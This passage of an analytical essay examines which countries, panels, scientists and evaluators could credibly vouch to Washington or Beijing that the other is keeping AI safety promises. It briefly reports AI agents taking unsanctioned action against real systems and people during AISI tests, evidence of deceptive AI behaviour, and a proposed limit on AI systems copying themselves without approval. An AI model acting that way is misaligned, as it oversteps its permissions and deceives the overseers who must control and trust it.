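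A better test came in July. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. AISI had recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The events reflected badly on the models and raised doubts about the safety of the testing, so AISI had two reasons to keep quiet. By publishing the account, it showed that it will report bad news about American technology, although it has not yet had to say that the American government broke a promise.

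AISI's access to China is much weaker. Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and China signed the declaration there. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged David Lammy, then foreign secretary, to raise the subject in Beijing. Such diplomacy lets British ministers question Chinese officials, but it doesn't let British engineers examine unreleased models. The engineers can download the models that Chinese companies publish, but so can the Americans, who therefore gain little from British test results.

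Britain would also lose a great deal if it wrongly vouched for China. It would share the danger from whatever China had concealed, and Washington might become less willing to share intelligence with it. These risks make a British endorsement more believable in Washington. However, Britain and the United States already share so much intelligence that a British opinion of Beijing may rest partly on American evidence, in which case it would partly repeat what Washington already knew.

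Britain's closeness to the United States weakens its credibility in Beijing. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for AISI, insisted that work with middle powers should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with Washington. Chinese officials would expect Britain to vouch for the Americans whether or not they deserved it. Britain is like the dove in the earlier worked example, whose refusal to endorse was more informative than his endorsement. AISI's complaints about American models should therefore interest Beijing more than its praise.

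France has sometimes had the opposite problem. At the AI summit that Emmanuel Macron hosted in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain declined. France showed that it could bring Beijing into an agreement and was willing to proceed without Washington. In June 2026, France chaired the G7 meeting at Évian, where leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners.

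But France has no testing record comparable to AISI's, and its interest in the result is more obvious. Mistral, the leading French AI company, competes with American and Chinese developers and would gain if customers lost confidence in either. A mistaken French endorsement would also damage France's standing as a host of negotiations, which Macron has worked hard to build. Beijing might listen more fairly to French diplomats than to British ones, but the French could tell it less about American laboratories.

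### The Paris Call and the call for a UN framework

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The participants agreed on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including incident reporting and verification (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

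It is less certain who did sign. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Some of the commitments would help an endorser. The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to gather them in a shared public collection. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. If the signatories kept these promises, officials in Beijing could compare several countries' tests of the same American model.

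The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could refuse nearly any request. The signatories agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc notes that they set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

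The Call is also one-sided, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it and no Chinese developer did. It could eventually let outsiders tell Beijing more about American models, but it doesn't give them anything new to tell Washington about Chinese ones.

Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a better place than Paris to seek their consent. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees an opening for Britain to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but only if both powers take part. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had recommended in October that Britain advance cooperation among middle powers. The two recommendations could conflict,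 since Britain may find it harder to look neutral to other G20 members if it has already organised the middle powers.

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN secretary-general António Guterres made a broader appeal in Barbados, urging countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

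A body with those powers could be a good witness for each country to the other, but Guterres could only ask governments to create one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Four days before the speech, Trump had told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation. China's state news agency reported the appeal prominently, which required no concession or commitment from Beijing.

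### Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and other go-betweens

Singapore has the easiest relations with both capitals. In 2025 it brought together researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, who produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities. Yang connects the Consensus with the government's ambition to be a "trusted hub" in *Transnational AI Ethics*. Agreeing on what to study is a modest achievement, since nobody has to admit anything about their own models, but the American and Chinese participants now have contacts in each other's countries.

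Tran describes Singapore's strengths as certification, auditing and data infrastructure, but the examples are all frameworks, partnerships and forums. In none of them does Singapore tell one power something unwelcome about its own AI or the other's. Singapore has a reason to be honest if it speaks, since a false endorsement would ruin its reputation, but it also has a reason to stay silent, since a true but damaging report could lose it American cloud business or Chinese goodwill. Washington and Beijing are also competing for AI partnerships in Southeast Asia, as CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes, and each could suspect the other of having won Singapore over.

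The United Arab Emirates has money, ambitious AI companies and good contacts in both capitals. It has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, so it has experience working with enemies who do not trust each other. But each side could count the prisoners it received, so neither had to rely on the UAE's opinion of the other's intentions.

The United Arab Emirates' AI industry needs advanced American chips, which it can buy only with Washington's permission. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. TechRound's *The US and China are negotiating AI’s future* questions whether the Gulf's neutrality can last. Beijing would have good reason to discount Emirati praise for the United States, because the Emirates are unlikely to criticise a government whose export licences they need. For the same reason,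 Emirati praise for China might impress Washington, but probably not enough to make up for the lack of any public record of frank testing.

A favourable report on China from South Korea would be harder to interpret, because an American official would have to guess whether it reflected the country's security interests or its trade. More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and its companies' factories in China have relied on American permission to bring in equipment, according to Tran. South Korea also depends on American troops for its defence and would be in danger if China deceived Washington. India has tried to speak for developing countries and has grown closer to the United States in technology. Its long border dispute with China would make its praise of Beijing surprising and therefore persuasive in Washington.

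Calvert's argument about biased advisers also suggests Japan. Japan fears Chinese power more than most American allies do, so Washington would take notice if Tokyo said China was keeping a promise. Japan also signed the Paris Call, according to the Dutch list. But its relations with Beijing broke down in November 2025 over Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's remarks about Taiwan. Japan's suspicion of China would make its endorsement persuasive, but it also makes it hard for Japan to learn enough to give one.

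Russia, whose president joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times, might be able to vouch for the United States in Beijing. Kydd's example of a believable mediator was a Russian envoy advising Serbia, a country Russia sympathised with. If Russia told China that the Americans were honouring a limit, Chinese officials would not suspect it of trying to please Washington, as they might suspect Britain. But Russia has no access to American laboratories, and it may not want the United States and China to become too friendly.

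### International panels and the network of institutes

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists the Americans Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer and the Chinese scientists Haitao Song and Jian Wang among them. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. An official in Washington who cited the panel in China's favour would therefore be relying on a body that the US government had opposed.

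The panel reports things that developers would rather not hear, but its findings should not change anyone's estimate of Chinese or American sincerity. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, spoke of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The panel would have found the same dangers whether or not either country meant to keep its promises, so in Bayes' terms the likelihood ratio is 1.

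The panel's independence has also come under attack. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This matters more in Beijing than in Washington, since both companies are American. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that the panel would lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy if it mishandled such problems, and that bodies like it decline without that balance.

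The International AI Safety Report is a separate assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over its content. China backed the report, but the United States, which had supported the previous edition, did not. The report therefore has the same weakness in Washington as the UN panel, and like the panel it relies mostly on published evidence.

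A government that heard the same warning from both bodies might mistake them for independent witnesses. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the panel and has taken part in the scientists' meetings described below. His organisation, LawZero, also supports the Paris Call. His judgment may be excellent, but much of this agreement comes from the same people reading the same research, just as the second hawk in the worked example repeats the first.

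National AI institutes have more direct experience of testing. In November 2024, the United States, eight other countries and the European Union formed a network of them, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call gives the network a role in making results easier to compare. Joint tests could show Washington that a British or Japanese result was not one institute's mistake. Beijing has less reason to accept the network's findings because China is not a member. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that China wants an equal role in setting international standards. The test results would be much more useful in Beijing if a Chinese institute worked on the same tests.

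### Scientists' meetings

The Pugwash conferences are the usual precedent for private talks among scientists from rival countries. At the first, in 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings have continued since. The Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to take part, so Western officials had reason to doubt how freely they spoke. The Soviet scientists also had contacts in Moscow that few Western diplomats could match.

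Pugwash did its most useful work on verification. At a conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal underground nuclear tests. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The governments failed to agree on how many inspections should accompany them, and the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. The scientists had not needed to vouch for Khrushchev, because their proposal gave him something specific to accept or refuse.

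Scientists achieved more under Gorbachev. In July 1986, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Americans working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. By letting them in, Gorbachev gave Washington better evidence of his attitude to inspection than any scientist's opinion of him could have.

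The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest equivalent in AI. They began in Britain in 2023, and senior Chinese and Western scientists have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on things no AI system should do, such as copy itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called on developers to show that their systems were safe, and on governments to agree on limits that others could verify.

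These are unwelcome messages for companies racing to build more capable AI. They contain no accusation that either government has broken its word, and like NATO's communiqués, they are weakened because everyone has to accept the wording. An American participant might learn more over dinner about whether Chinese laboratories take a danger seriously, but he would risk his reputation and perhaps his future invitations if he reported this in Washington. A Chinese participant who brought home a favourable view of the Americans might risk more.

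Such people can compare notes with many colleagues. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). China overtook Britain as the United States' largest research partner in 2017. Most American work on AI safety still has no foreign co-author, so these ties may be weakest in the field where an endorser would need them.

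### Evaluators with access to laboratories

Outside evaluators see more of a model than any diplomat or panel does, but usually only with the developer's permission. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that none outside the European Union legally required a model's developer to submit to evaluation, and that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. A witness doesn't need the power to act, since she only has to report what she saw, but without a legal right to examine the model she depends on the company she is judging.

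That dependence can affect what an evaluator publishes. METR, an American non-profit, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot be sure what it would have written without that requirement. An evaluator may lose access for offending a laboratory sooner than it would lose credibility for missing a danger.

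Evaluators who work at Anthropic's invitation are also unlikely to reassure Chinese officials, however good their tests are. Lim reports that on 14 September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry sharply rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over an essay that described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

Chinese evaluators might persuade Chinese officials. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of both Chinese and American models in 2025. It could test only models already available to outsiders, so it knew no more about American companies' unreleased systems than AISI knows about Chinese ones. Washington would also suspect a Chinese state institute of protecting Chinese developers. Pairs of evaluators, one from each country, could test the same model and publish their disagreements, but each company would first have to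 give the rival country's experts access.

The two powers could also do without a witness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and each verify compliance independently. The draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the two can respond quickly. They would not have to find someone both trust, but each would have to accept inspection or spying by the other, which may be harder than accepting it from a third country such as Singapore.

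### How close anyone comes to Thatcher's position

The table compares Thatcher's position in 1984 with the most promising candidates now. The ratings are this reference's own.

| Condition | Thatcher on Gorbachev, to Washington | Britain on China, to Washington | Singapore on China, to Washington | Britain on the United States, to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Lunch and an afternoon with the probable next leader | Official talks and published models | Frequent contact, but no known access to secret models | Tests of American models by agreement |
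| Competence | Good at judging how he argued, doubtful at judging sincerity | Strong on models, unproven on intentions | Good on standards, unproven on intentions | Strong on models, weaker on the government's plans |
| Recipient's trust | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| Bad news | Reported his loyalty to the Soviet system and his search for allied divisions | Reported on AI agents, untested on Chinese promises | No clear example | Reported on AI agents, untested on American promises |
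| Independence | Partial, after advice from Brown and Trudeau | Partial, because of shared intelligence | Fairly high | Partial, because companies grant the access |

Britain would need better access to China before it could vouch for Xi's government in Washington as Thatcher did for Gorbachev. Trump has already met Xi several times, so a British prime minister's impression of him would add little. Washington lacks a view of the Chinese laboratories and the officials who control them. If a Chinese company let Britain's AISI test a model before release and publish the results without the company's approval, Britain would have information about China that the Americans did not.

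No one comes close to filling this role in Beijing. Thatcher could persuade Reagan partly because she had been as hostile to Moscow as he was. The equivalent for China would be a government that shared its suspicion of the United States but had access to American AI laboratories, which have strong reasons to keep such a government out. Singapore is less suspicious of Washington than Beijing is, but Chinese officials have fewer reasons to dismiss Singapore than to dismiss Britain. It would be a stronger candidate if it tested models from both countries and published a finding that one of them had asked it to withhold.
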